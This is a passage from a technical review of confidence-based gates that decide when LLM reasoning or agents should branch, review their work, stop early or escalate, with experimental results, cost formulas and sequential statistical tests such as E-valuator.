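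A separate release level stops the gate from switching on and off with every small fluctuation. After triggering, the gate stays in an uncertain state until confidence is at least 2% above the threshold, which means 15.3 for a threshold of 15.0. Each further segment in that state triggers another round of branching while the budget lasts, so the release level reduces repeated firing but does not prevent it. In a test that allowed ten rounds, the gate fired 6.8 times per problem with no margin, 5.5 times with the 2% margin, and 9.2 times with a 20% margin, because the larger margin kept it in the uncertain state for longer.

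The table averages results over four mathematics contests of 30 problems each. Tokens are totals for all four.

| Model | Plain vote of 512 | DeepConf, strict threshold | DeepLook |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 83.0% (1,561 million) | 86.6% (469 million) | 85.8% (59 million) |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.4% (936 million) | 81.7% (431 million) | 82.5% (47 million) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.3% (2,515 million) | 92.3% (583 million) | 95.0% (75 million) |
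| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.6% (1,266 million) | 92.6% (272 million) | 93.4% (32 million) |

Yang and colleagues claim that DeepLook is as accurate as DeepConf with far fewer tokens. It matched or beat DeepConf in 12 of 16 combinations of model and contest, which is not a statistically significant advantage (p = 0.118), and used 87% fewer tokens on average. The comparison does not include a plain vote using the same number of tokens as DeepLook, which would be enough for 13 to 26 complete traces per problem, depending on the model. The accuracy of voting levels off early on many problems, so part of the saving may come from using fewer traces rather than from choosing where to branch.

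Other tests in the paper do suggest that choosing among branches helps. On HMMT 2025, triggering the gate and continuing from a random branch improved on a single ordinary trace by 4.9 points for Qwen3-32B and 0.1 points for DeepSeek-8B. For DeepSeek-8B, a vote over unranked branches scored 64.0%, following only the top-ranked branch scored 61.9%, and the full method scored 69.3%. Rewriting a doubtful passage seems to help little unless something then selects the better version.

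The evidence for the trigger itself is weaker. Qwen3-32B's wrong traces averaged 11.6 uncertain segments and its right ones 5.7. The first uncertain segment came 24% of the way through wrong traces and 41% of the way through right ones. Trace length may again explain both differences, since a longer trace has more chances to trigger the gate, and a first trigger after the same number of tokens comes proportionally earlier in a longer trace.

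Branching by confidence also fails when a model is confidently wrong about a fact. An invented fact can lead to a smooth continuation, which the look-ahead then ranks highly. On graduate-level science questions, DeepLook scored 64.6% with DeepSeek-8B, compared with 71.7% for DeepConf.

### An agent that reviews its own doubts

In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) use stated confidence to decide when an agent should review an action before taking it. At every step, the agent proposes an action, states its confidence from 0 to 1, and explains any doubts. The system keeps the confidence and the explanation in the agent's history, where they can influence later steps.

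If confidence is below a threshold, the system returns the explanation to the agent and prompts it for a new response that addresses it. The system samples three responses, each of which the agent can revise up to three times. It then scores each distinct action by adding the confidences of the responses that propose it and dividing by three. If two responses propose going to a shelf, with confidences of 0.85 and 0.80, and one proposes examining the desk again, with 0.95, the system chooses the shelf because it scores 0.55 and the desk scores 0.32.

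Some versions show the agent only its five latest steps. If the winning score is still below the threshold, these versions load the full history and repeat the review. The tested thresholds ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. If only two of the three responses agree, their score is at most 0.67, so any disagreement leads to this second review.

The main tests used 140 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld and 140 shopping tasks from WebShop.

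| Method | Household tasks completed | Shopping tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Review at every step | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Majority of six samples at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Confidence kept in the history, no reviews | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reviews at low confidence, confidence not kept | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Both | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Most of the gain comes from the reviews. Reviewing only at low confidence did better than reviewing at every step, but the selective version also compared three responses, so the confidence gate may not explain the whole difference. On 100 open-ended research tasks, the method raised the report score from 50.6 to 52.0 out of 100 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also scored the reports.

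On the 140 household tasks, the method completed 20 of the 51 that the ordinary agent had failed, and failed 5 of the 89 that the ordinary agent had completed. The paper reports this as correcting 14.3% of the agent's failures and spoiling 3.6% of its successes, but both percentages are shares of all 140 tasks. The method corrected four failures for every success it spoiled, which is a good result, and a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

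The threshold gave only coarse control over how many steps were reviewed. With the full history available, raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 increased the share of steps reviewed from 36% to 77%, because so many of the agent's confidence scores fell between those values. Success rose from 87.9% to 92.1%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 led to still more reviews, but success fell to 90.0%.

Confidence after a review was also a poor guide to whether the review had worked. It rose in more than 90% of cases, and often rose more on tasks that the agent later failed. Zhang and colleagues describe agents that start with justified doubts, invent a plausible explanation, and become confident in a bad plan.

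### Is stated confidence the better trigger?

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for using stated confidence instead of token probabilities, but they don't compare the two in an experiment. One reason is that many of the strongest models don't provide token probabilities. This is a good practical reason, but it has no bearing on which signal is more accurate.

They also argue that token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, while stated confidence summarises the reasoning as a whole. The results described earlier support their criticism of token probabilities more than their case for stated confidence. In Mavi and colleagues' tests of individual steps, stated confidence ranked arithmetic steps better than token probabilities did, but conversation steps much worse. On the household tasks, the agent's confidence at the last step predicted success very well, with an AUROC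 of 0.97. However, the gate acts on earlier steps, and the paper does not measure how well confidence at those steps identifies bad actions.

The third reason is that an explanation shows what to fix. In one household task, the agent had to examine a bowl under a desk lamp. It found the bowl, noted that it could not see a lamp, and after a review went to look for one. The ordinary agent kept picking up the bowl and putting it down until it ran out of steps. But a system could also use token probabilities to trigger the gate and then ask for the same explanation. This is therefore a reason to ask for an explanation before a review, whatever signal starts it.

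### When a false trigger creates doubt

A review prompt gives the model a hint that something is wrong, and models respond to such hints even when the hints have no basis. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) let models reason about a question, then added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" to the end of the reasoning. The model could continue reasoning before it chose to answer or call a tool for help. Everything before the added sentence was identical, so any difference in what the model did next came from that sentence.

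Expressing doubt led to more tool calls than expressing confidence in all 18 combinations of nine open models and two sets of questions. The median difference was 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points.

The changes had little to do with whether the model needed help. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a change as appropriate if the model switched to the tool on a question it got wrong unaided, or switched to answering on a question it got right. A median of 42% of changes were appropriate, about 2 points better than if the same number of changes had been made on random questions. Without any added sentence, the models' choices were at least slightly informative, since in 17 of the 18 combinations they called the tool more often on questions they would get wrong.

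The experiment measured decisions to seek help, not correct answers lost, and an unnecessary tool call may do no harm. The risk of losing a correct answer is greater when the system prompts the model for a new one. Zhang and colleagues' prompt requests "a better response", which implies that the first was not good enough. They attribute the tasks their method caused to fail mainly to overcorrection. In one, the agent had correctly identified a pen on a desk, but its confidence was slightly below the threshold. The review raised the possibility that the pen was a pencil, and the agent went to search a drawer and ran out of steps.

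*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked to reconsider their answers made helpful and harmful changes at similar rates. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, reconsidering was no better than answering again from scratch for four of five models, and slightly worse for the fifth. GPT-4o went from 80.1% to 78.7%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 94.8% to 95.3%. Human participants improved from 83.0% to 88.0% under the same conditions. Most of the models date from 2024, but tests of GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern.

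Tao and colleagues attribute this to the lack of new information. That can't be the whole explanation in mathematics, where the question already determines the answer and further calculation can uncover a mistake. But it does explain why just asking the model to reconsider helps little.

In the notation used above, a review changes accuracy on the interrupted traces by $(1-b)\,r - b\,g$. It helps only if

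$$\frac{r}{g} > \frac{b}{1-b}.$$

The larger the share of interrupted traces that would have been right anyway, the better the reviews must be to raise accuracy. If half would have been right, a review only has to be more likely to fix a wrong trace than to spoil a right one. If 80% would have been right, it has to be more than four times as likely to fix a wrong trace as to spoil a right one.

### Choosing between the actions

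A system can also learn which action to take. In *CoRefine*, Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read the token confidence of a finished trace and choose whether to accept the answer, have the model re-examine it, or have it try a different method. The system used about 2.7 rounds per problem and about 1/190 of the tokens needed for a vote over 512 traces. When most of the network's decisions on a problem were to accept, the answer was right 92.6% of the time.

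There is less evidence to support the choice between re-examining and changing method. When a wrong trace had no record of a later attempt, its training label came from rules of thumb, such as treating large swings in confidence as a sign that the model needed a new method. Wrong traces also began with slightly higher confidence than right ones, so an early drop is a doubtful reason to abandon an approach.

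Reviewing makes most sense when much of the work in the trace is sound and the system can identify a specific problem, such as a failed test or a missing object. The prompt should allow the model to keep its answer, and the system should keep the original until the replacement does better on an independent check.

Restarting is better when the error lies in an early assumption, or when the model usually finishes quickly once it finds the right approach. But restarting discards any sound work in the old attempt, and an agent may first have to undo actions it has already taken, since deleting the text doesn't reverse them.

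Branching suits problems whose answers can be chosen by vote, because the other branches can then outweigh one bad replacement. Branching needs enough memory to run many continuations at once. For factual questions, it also needs an outside source to choose between them, since the most confident branch may depend on an invented fact.

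## Setting the threshold so that false triggers stay rare over many steps

A developer who can estimate how much harm a false trigger and a missed error do can calculate the threshold for a single decision. That calculation is not enough for a gate that checks every step of a long task, because each check adds another chance of a false trigger.

### A threshold from costs

Let $p$ be the probability that the work is wrong, $c_F$ the cost of a false trigger and $c_M$ the cost of a missed error. Firing costs $(1-p)\,c_F$ on average, and staying silent costs $p\,c_M$. Firing is therefore cheaper when

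$$p\,c_M > (1-p)\,c_F, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}.$$

Suppose a false trigger wastes 3 minutes and a missed error takes 27 minutes to fix. The threshold is then 3/(3 + 27), so the gate should fire when the chance of an error is above 10%. At a 20% chance of error, firing wastes 2.4 minutes on average, while not firing loses 5.4. If a missed error also took only 3 minutes to fix, the threshold would be 50%.

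This rule assumes that firing costs nothing extra when the work is wrong. A human review takes the same time whether the work is right or wrong, and for that case *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that the gate should fire when the chance of error exceeds the cost of the review divided by the cost of the error. With the same figures, that threshold is 3/27, or about 11%.

*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the penalty for a wrong answer to set the threshold for agents that answer questions from a hospital database. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points, and withholding an answer that the database could have supplied earns nothing. The gate should therefore deliver an answer only if the answer has at least a $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ chance of being right, which is 50%, 80% or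 90% when $\lambda$ is 1, 4 or 9.

At the lowest penalty, the gate raised GPT-4o's average score from 0.08 to 0.24. The agent answered 55% of questions instead of 84%, and 69% of its answers were right instead of 54%. At the highest penalty, the ungated agent scored −3.02. The gate prevented these losses by withholding nearly every answer, which made the agent useless. The gated agent scored 0.03, which is what a system would get by refusing every question.

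The rule needs calibrated probabilities. If a model's confidence is 20 points too high, a gate that should fire below 90% will fire only when the true chance of being right is below 70%. *Act or Escalate?* also proves that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias, whether the confidence is too high or too low.

No such formula gives the threshold for stopping an agent partway. Stopping on an estimate made midway can cut off a trajectory whose final answer would have passed, and the scoring rule gives no credit for the computation saved. Song and colleagues therefore chose the threshold by trying values on past trajectories. At the lowest penalty, early stopping saved 13–28% of the agents' steps with little or no loss in score.

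The gate can sometimes also run a further check before it decides. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that compares the cost of a check with its expected benefit. In the paper's example, an agent is about to send a parcel to an address it stored sixty days ago. Suppose the address has a 10% chance of being out of date, a check costs 1, and cancelling the shipment costs 20. If the parcel contains leaflets worth 5, sending it unchecked costs 0.5 on average, so the check isn't worth making. If it contains goods worth 500, sending it unchecked costs 50 on average, while making a reliable check and cancelling if necessary costs 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.

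A check is useful only if some possible result would change what the agent does. When an error would be very serious and the check is unreliable, even a favourable result leaves too much risk, so the agent should decline without checking. On one set of simulated tasks, the gate spent 34% less on checks than a version that did not adapt to each result, and neither version let a harmful action through. On a second set, the gate spent 21% less but let a harmful action through in 8% of cases.

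### How false triggers add up

Suppose a gate fires falsely on 2% of steps and a correct trajectory has 30 steps. If the false triggers are independent, the trajectory has a $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%, chance of finishing without interruption. The gate therefore interrupts about 45% of correct trajectories of that length.

| False triggers per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
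| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

To interrupt only 5% of correct 30-step trajectories, the gate could fire falsely on no more than about 0.17% of steps.

Real scores are seldom independent across steps, since a trajectory that looks doubtful at one step often looks doubtful at the next. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two gates that each let 98% of successful attempts through. Together they let through 98% if they stop the same attempts, but only 96% if they stop different ones. Similarly, a false-trigger rate of 2% per step over 30 steps could interrupt anything from 2% to 60% of correct trajectories, so a developer has to measure the rate per trajectory directly.

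Measured false-trigger rates per trajectory vary widely. *AgentForesight* (2026) had models audit the work of agent teams in progress. DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised false alarms on 43% of error-free runs, GPT-4.1 on 86%, and a small model trained for the job on 2.4%. *BAGEN* (2026) tested a gate that prompts the agent at each turn to judge whether the task is still feasible, and stops the run if the agent answers no. The false-trigger rate was 2.2% for Opus and 6.6% for GPT-5.2. The gate saved 28% of the tokens on Opus's failed trajectories and 64% on GPT-5.2's.

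### Why a calibrated score does not limit false triggers

A gate that rejects work with less than a 1% chance of success can reject more than 1% of successful work, even when the score is perfectly calibrated. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a toy example.

If their example is scaled up to 20,000 trajectories, the verifier gives 19,800 of them a 0.5% chance of success, and 99 of those succeed. It gives the other 200 a 50% chance, and 100 succeed. Both scores match the actual success rates, but a gate that rejects everything below 1% still rejects 99 of the 199 successful trajectories, about half.

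The score is the probability that a trajectory with that score succeeds. The false trigger rate is the probability that a successful trajectory gets a low score, which also depends on how many trajectories receive each score. Here, low scores are so common that half of all successful trajectories have one, even though each low-scoring trajectory is almost certain to fail.

Rejecting all 19,800 may still be the right decision. Under the cost rule, a developer should stop them if each one costs more to run than a 0.5% chance of success is worth. A limit on false triggers instead lets the developer promise that the gate will seldom interrupt work that would have succeeded.

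### Evidence that builds up over a trajectory

E-valuator, the method that Sadhuka and colleagues propose, turns the scores of any verifier into a gate with such a limit. After each step, the verifier scores the trajectory so far. The method treats the resulting sequence of scores as a draw from one of two distributions, one for trajectories that will succeed and one for trajectories that will fail. The running evidence of failure after step $t$ is the likelihood ratio

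$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{p_{\text{success}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)},$$

which is how many times more probable the scores so far would be in a failing trajectory than in a successful one.

Suppose a verifier marks each step high or low, independently of the other steps. It gives a low mark to 20% of the steps in successful trajectories and 50% of the steps in failing ones. Each low mark then multiplies the evidence of failure by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each high mark multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the evidence starts at 1 and the marks are low, low, high, low, low, its successive values are 2.5, 6.3, 3.9, 9.8 and 24.4.

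In a successful trajectory, the evidence is multiplied by 2.5 a fifth of the time and by 0.625 the rest. The average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average.

Ville's inequality, published in 1939, limits the chance that such a gambler ever reaches a given sum. Suppose many gamblers each start with 1 and leave the table if they reach 20. Because the game is fair, their average holding stays at 1, so at most one in 20 of them can reach 20. This limit holds however long they play and however often anyone checks their winnings. A gate that fires when the evidence reaches 20 will therefore interrupt at most 5% of successful trajectories, whatever their length. To keep that share at or below $\alpha$, the threshold is $1/\alpha$.

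The likelihood ratio is also a good choice for catching failures because, in failing trajectories, its logarithm grows faster on average than that of any other measure that obeys the same inequality.

### A threshold from past successes

The two distributions are unknown in practice, so E-valuator estimates their ratio from past trajectories with known outcomes. For each step number, it fits a simple classifier that predicts success from the scores so far, then corrects for how common success is. If 60% of trajectories succeed and the classifier gives the current one a 30% chance of success, the estimated ratio is (0.7/0.3) × (0.6/0.4) = 3.5.

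An estimated ratio may drift upwards even in successful trajectories, and then Ville's inequality no longer applies. So E-valuator sets its threshold from past trajectories that it did not use to fit the classifiers. For each successful one, it records the highest evidence reached at any step. A gate interrupts a successful trajectory exactly when this value exceeds the threshold, so there is no need to check each step separately.

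The method starts at the value that 91% of these maxima stay below, then moves up the sorted list until the chance of setting the threshold too low is at most $\delta$. It moves up because an unlucky sample could make the starting value too low. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gate then interrupts at most a fraction $\alpha$ of successful trajectories.

The highest threshold the data can supply is the largest maximum in the list. It is too low only if all $n$ maxima fall in the bottom $1-\alpha$ of the true distribution, which happens with probability of at most $(1-\alpha)^n$. The sample is therefore large enough when

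$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

For a 9% level with a 1% allowance for failure, the developer needs at least 49 successful trajectories (4.605/0.0943 = 48.8). With fewer, the method sets the threshold to infinity, so the gate never fires.

Adding the two numbers gives a limit of 10% overall. Sadhuka and colleagues divide every target in the same nine-to-one proportion, which leads to these minimum samples:

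| Overall limit on false triggers | Successful trajectories needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 8 |
| 20% | 20 |
| 10% | 49 |
| 5% | 116 |
| 1% | 765 |

These counts cover only the trajectories that set the threshold. The experiments used an equal number to fit the classifiers, so an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time would need about 400 labelled trajectories in total for the 10% limit. With the minimum number of trajectories, the threshold is the most extreme value in the sample, so the gate will probably miss many failures. More data lets the method choose a lower threshold for the same limit.

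Ruan and colleagues arrive at the same arithmetic for a gate that reads an agent's hidden states in each of its first six rounds. They try 46,656 ways of dividing the permitted false triggers among the rounds, choose the best, and test it once on new data, because the best of thousands of settings will look better than it is. Certifying with 95% confidence that the gate keeps at least 98% of successful attempts requires 149 successes with no false triggers, and certifying 99% requires 299. In simulated crafting and shopping tasks, the gate saved 25–60% of tokens when set to keep 90% of successes and 14–45% when set to keep 95%. These savings were obtained with settings chosen by the search, without the optional certification.

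### What E-valuator achieved

Sadhuka and colleagues ran tests on six sets of questions with three agents. The table gives results on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, with the limit on false triggers set at 40%. The raw verifier is a gate that fires when the verifier's estimated chance of success drops below 40%.

| Method | Failures caught | False triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier | 84% | 60% |
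| Estimated evidence, with a variant of Ville's threshold | 84% | 41% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Raw scores, with E-valuator's way of setting the threshold | 36% | 12% |

E-valuator caught slightly fewer failures than the raw verifier and produced about half as many false triggers. The last method also kept false triggers within the limit, but its rate was far below it, so the table doesn't compare it with E-valuator at equal rates of false triggers.

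A limit of 40% is loose. Even at 31%, the gate interrupts almost a third of the work that would have succeeded, which few users would accept unless a retry takes little time and compute. The verifiers in the study had AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.70. The statistical method can keep false triggers below a limit with any verifier, but a weak verifier will still catch few failures when the limit is strict.

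On the MATH problems, the agent answered 57% correctly without a gate. With E-valuator it answered 49% correctly and used 84% as many tokens. The user would therefore lose about one in seven of the right answers, while tokens per right answer would fall by only about 2%. E-valuator was still the best of the gates tested, since the others needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach similar accuracy, but someone who mainly wants right answers might as well leave the gate off. The user also benefits from E-valuator because many of the trajectories it halted would have ended in wrong answers.

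Stopping saves more when most attempts fail. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace the verifier's scores with a readable rule learned from past trajectories. The rule matches combinations of events such as repeated failed actions and tool errors. Each match increases the evidence, and the gate fires at a threshold of the same $1/\alpha$ form. They tested the gate on 120 software tasks with a small coding agent that solved only 22. It stopped 29 of the 98 failing attempts and 3 of the 22 successful ones, which saved 34% of the tokens and cut tokens per solved task by about 24%. With only 22 successes, though, the true rate of false triggers could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%.

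### Stopping without a calibration set

Collecting labelled trajectories for every model and task is expensive. In October, *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) proposed a rule that needs no labelled trajectories to determine when a model can stop reasoning and answer.

After each paragraph of reasoning, the system asks for a trial answer and counts how many times in a row the answer has stayed the same, up to eight. It divides the count by eight and smooths the result to get a stability signal between 0 and 1. It then compares the signal with the signal's own slow-moving average. Let $\phi_t$ be the difference at step $t$. The evidence for stopping is

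$$E_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1+\lambda_i\phi_i),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is a stake between 0 and 0.5 that depends only on earlier steps. If the signal stays 0.3 above its average and the stake is 0.5, each step multiplies the evidence by 1.15, and the evidence passes 10 after 17 steps. With $\alpha$ set to 0.1, the system stops there and takes the current answer. A second process accumulates evidence when the signal falls, and it can make the system give up on the question.

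The test's hypothesis is that the signal has no upward drift, meaning that the expected value of the next $\phi$, given everything so far, is zero or less. If this is true, the evidence does not tend to grow, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Calculating this bound requires no knowledge of the model or the questions, so the rule needs no calibration set.

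But the hypothesis is not about whether the answer is right, so, as with DEER, the system can stop on a mistake that the model has settled on, even if the test works perfectly. Lee and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and measured its effect on three models and four sets of mathematics problems. When $\alpha$ was 0.1, the rule stopped 36% of the traces that would have ended with the right answer while their answer was still wrong. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.01 reduced this to 19%.

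Even the narrower guarantee is doubtful in practice. A slow average lags behind a rising signal, so the differences tend to be positive and the evidence grows. For this case, Lee and colleagues give a weaker bound, α multiplied by a constant that they estimate from the data to be between 158 and 1,118. Even with $\alpha$ at 0.01, this bound is above 1, so it doesn't limit the probability.

The rule can still be useful, with $\alpha$ adjusting how cautious it is. When the rule could only stop and answer, it averaged 56.7% accuracy with half the tokens of full reasoning, compared with 54.5% for the best alternative, which used 50 calibration traces. Full reasoning reached 72.6%. The alternative's thresholds also transferred poorly from one model or set of problems to another. A developer who needs a limit on wrong answers would have to add a calibration step, as Lee and colleagues recommend.

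### When the guarantees lapse

The guarantee on a threshold set from past trajectories holds only if future trajectories resemble them. Chen and colleagues state this assumption formally as exchangeability, which means that reordering old and new cases must not change their joint probability, separately among successful trajectories and among failing ones. A new model, a rewritten prompt, a different verifier or a harder mix of tasks can violate this assumption. Ruan and colleagues say that after such a change, the developer must retrain the predictor and reset the thresholds using newly labelled data.

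The limit is also an average over all successful trajectories. Suppose 90% of them come from easy tasks, where the gate interrupts 5%, and 10% come from hard tasks, where it interrupts 55%. The overall rate is 10%, which meets a 10% limit, but users with hard tasks lose more than half of their successes. Because false rejections can cluster on hard tasks, developers should measure the rate on those tasks separately.

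The gate's own actions can also undermine the guarantee. The calculation holds if the gate halts the trajectory when it triggers. But if the gate sends the trajectory for review and then lets the agent continue, the later scores come from a reviewed trajectory, and the calibration set contained none. The limit on false triggers then covers only the first trigger. To set a threshold for later triggers, the developer needs examples that include the review.

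Recalibrating the gate from its own records can make it halt more good trajectories each time. A halted trajectory has no final outcome, so the records leave out the trajectories that would have succeeded but on which the evidence rose highest. Suppose the gate halts 10% of the trajectories that would have succeeded, and the developer resets the threshold to halt 10% of the successes that remain in the records. The new gate halts 19% of all trajectories that would have succeeded, and after another round it halts 27%. Developers can prevent this by letting a random sample of trajectories run to the end and recording where the gate would have fired.

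## Testing whether the gate helps before relying on it

A limit on false triggers controls how often a gate interrupts work that would have succeeded, but not how the task turns out after an interruption. An agent interrupted by mistake may still finish the task, and a correct trigger may lead to a repair that fixes nothing. To find out whether a gate improves results, a developer has to run the same tasks with and without it.

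### Recoveries and disruptions

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compare each task's outcome in the two runs. A recovery is a task that fails without the gate and succeeds with it. A disruption is a task that succeeds without the gate and fails with it. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that fail without the gate, $r$ the share of those failures that the gate recovers, and $d$ the share of successes that it disrupts. Then

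$$\text{change in success rate} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d.$$

The gate helps when $p\,r > (1-p)\,d$. Adding $p\,d$ to both sides gives $p\,(r+d) > d$, so the failure rate must exceed a break-even value of

$$p^* = \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

Suppose a gate recovers 20% of failures and disrupts 25% of successes. It then helps overall only if the agent would fail more than about 56% of tasks without it. If the agent fails 60 of 100 tasks, the gate recovers 12 and disrupts 10, a net gain of two. If a better agent fails 40, the same rates give 8 recoveries and 15 disruptions, a net loss of seven.

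*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same rule for any extra model call that can change an answer. For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, the recovery rate must exceed 19 times the disruption rate for the gate to help. A gate that disrupts more than about 5% of successes therefore lowers the success rate even if it repairs every failure.

The earlier formula for reviewing doubtful traces covered only the traces that a gate interrupts. Here $r$ and $d$ cover all tasks, so they also depend on how often the gate fires. For models that revise their own answers, *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separates how often the gate fires from what the revision does. The recovery rate $r$ is the share of wrong answers on which the gate fires, multiplied by the chance that a revision fixes them. The disruption rate $d$ is the share of right answers on which it fires,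 multiplied by the chance that a revision spoils them. A more accurate signal improves only the first factor in each product. If a gate catches 90% of failures but its repairs work 10% of the time, it recovers only 9% of failures.

### An accurate critic that lowered success

Vasudev and colleagues trained a verifier, which they call a critic, to estimate the probability that an agent will fail its task, based on the agent's trajectory. The critic has 0.6 billion parameters and achieved an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. The gate fired when the estimate exceeded 60%, up to three times per task.

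They tried two simple responses. With rollback, the system undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. With an appended warning, the system kept the action but told the agent that the action might lead to failure. They tested each response with the critic's original scores and with scores adjusted by temperature scaling, which makes four gated versions. The table gives average success rates, mostly over three runs.

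| Tasks | Agent | Without the gate | Range of the four gated versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 100 questions needing several facts | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA, 30 planning and tool-use tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld, 202 simulated household tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
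| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

MiniMax lost at least 25 points on HotpotQA in every gated version, while GLM lost between 0 and 4. The largest gain was 2.8 points, on ALFWorld, where Qwen solved about 17 tasks instead of 12 with an appended warning. Vasudev and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.014 for this gain. If that value has not been corrected for the four versions, the corrected value is 0.056.

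Much of MiniMax's loss came from tasks it never answered. On HotpotQA, the share of such tasks rose from 3% to 46%. One of Qwen's runs shows how this can happen. The question was which star of the TV series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, and the agent had the answer, Laurie Metcalf, at once. The gate fired, so the agent began a search, which triggered the gate again, and this repeated until it ran out of steps.

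A gate with a high AUROC still fired on many tasks that the agent could solve alone. In one of Qwen's HotpotQA runs, the gate fired at least three times on 78 of the 100 tasks. The ungated agent had solved 58 of the 100 and failed 42, so at least 36 of those 78 were tasks it could solve alone. That is a false-trigger rate of at least 62% (36 of 58). AUROC does not depend on the threshold, and this one was measured on only 21 held-out tasks. An early interruption can also lower the critic's scores for the rest of a trajectory. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a high AUROC does not make a gate safe, but weaker evidence about gates that seldom fire on good work.

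### Threshold, timing and calibration

Changing the threshold did not make the gate help. Vasudev and colleagues tried six values from 0.4 to 0.9 with Qwen on HotpotQA, using rollback and rescaled scores. The best threshold, 0.7, scored 54%, compared with 57% without a gate. This three-point gap may be noise, since the 0.6 threshold scored 51% in this test and 54.7% in the main results.

Using the critic's scores to decide when to interrupt the agent helped little. The success rate was 51% with the critic at the usual threshold and 49% with a gate that interrupted equally often without using the scores. Interrupting at random on half of all steps lowered success to 42%. Most of the loss seems to come from interrupting this agent at all.

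Nearly all the harm came from the gate firing in the first two steps, on tasks the agent would have solved immediately. One question asked for the Cantonese slang term that can mean "ghost man" and refers to Westerners. Without the gate, the agent answered "Gweilo" at once, but after the gate interrupted it three times, it gave the term in Chinese characters, which was scored as wrong. Vasudev and colleagues recommend keeping the gate off until the third step, which they estimate recovers two or three points.

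That rule does not suit every task. On ALFWorld, the gain disappeared when the gate could fire only late in the trajectory. Rollback scored 4.3% and the warning scored 5.8%, the same as with no gate. On HotpotQA, an agent whose gate waited until after step 5 scored 53%, still four points below the ungated agent. Either some harm comes later than the paper's analysis suggests, or the gap is noise.

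The calibrated (rescaled) scores gave better results in five of six comparisons on GAIA but worse results in five of six on ALFWorld. Most of these differences are small.

In effect, rescaling only moved the threshold. For GLM, temperature scaling used $T = 8.81$, so a rescaled score of 0.60 corresponds to an original score of 0.97, and the gate fired 71% less often. For MiniMax, $T$ was 1.05, so the equivalent threshold was 0.605 and the gate fired only 3% less often. Firing less often is useful when interruptions mostly do harm, but it makes results worse when they mostly help.

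### A pilot with too few successes

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring the recovery and disruption rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before using a gate. Their own pilot covered 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen. The ungated agent failed about 89% of the time, and the gate recovered about 12% of the failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes. The break-even failure rate is therefore

$$p^* = \frac{0.56}{0.12 + 0.56} \approx 82\%.$$

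By this rule, the gate is worth using because 89% is above 82%. The expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or about 4.5 points.

The 4.5-point gain that the paper presents as a prediction comes from putting the pilot's own rates into the formula, which can only return the pilot's result. It differs from the 4.7-point gain that the pilot measured for rollback only because of rounding. A real test needs tasks that were not in the pilot.

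The disruption rate is also poorly known, because 50 tasks at an 11% success rate yield only five or six successes per run. If a gate disrupts three of five successes, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 95%. With a recovery rate of 12%, the break-even could be anywhere from 55% to 89%.

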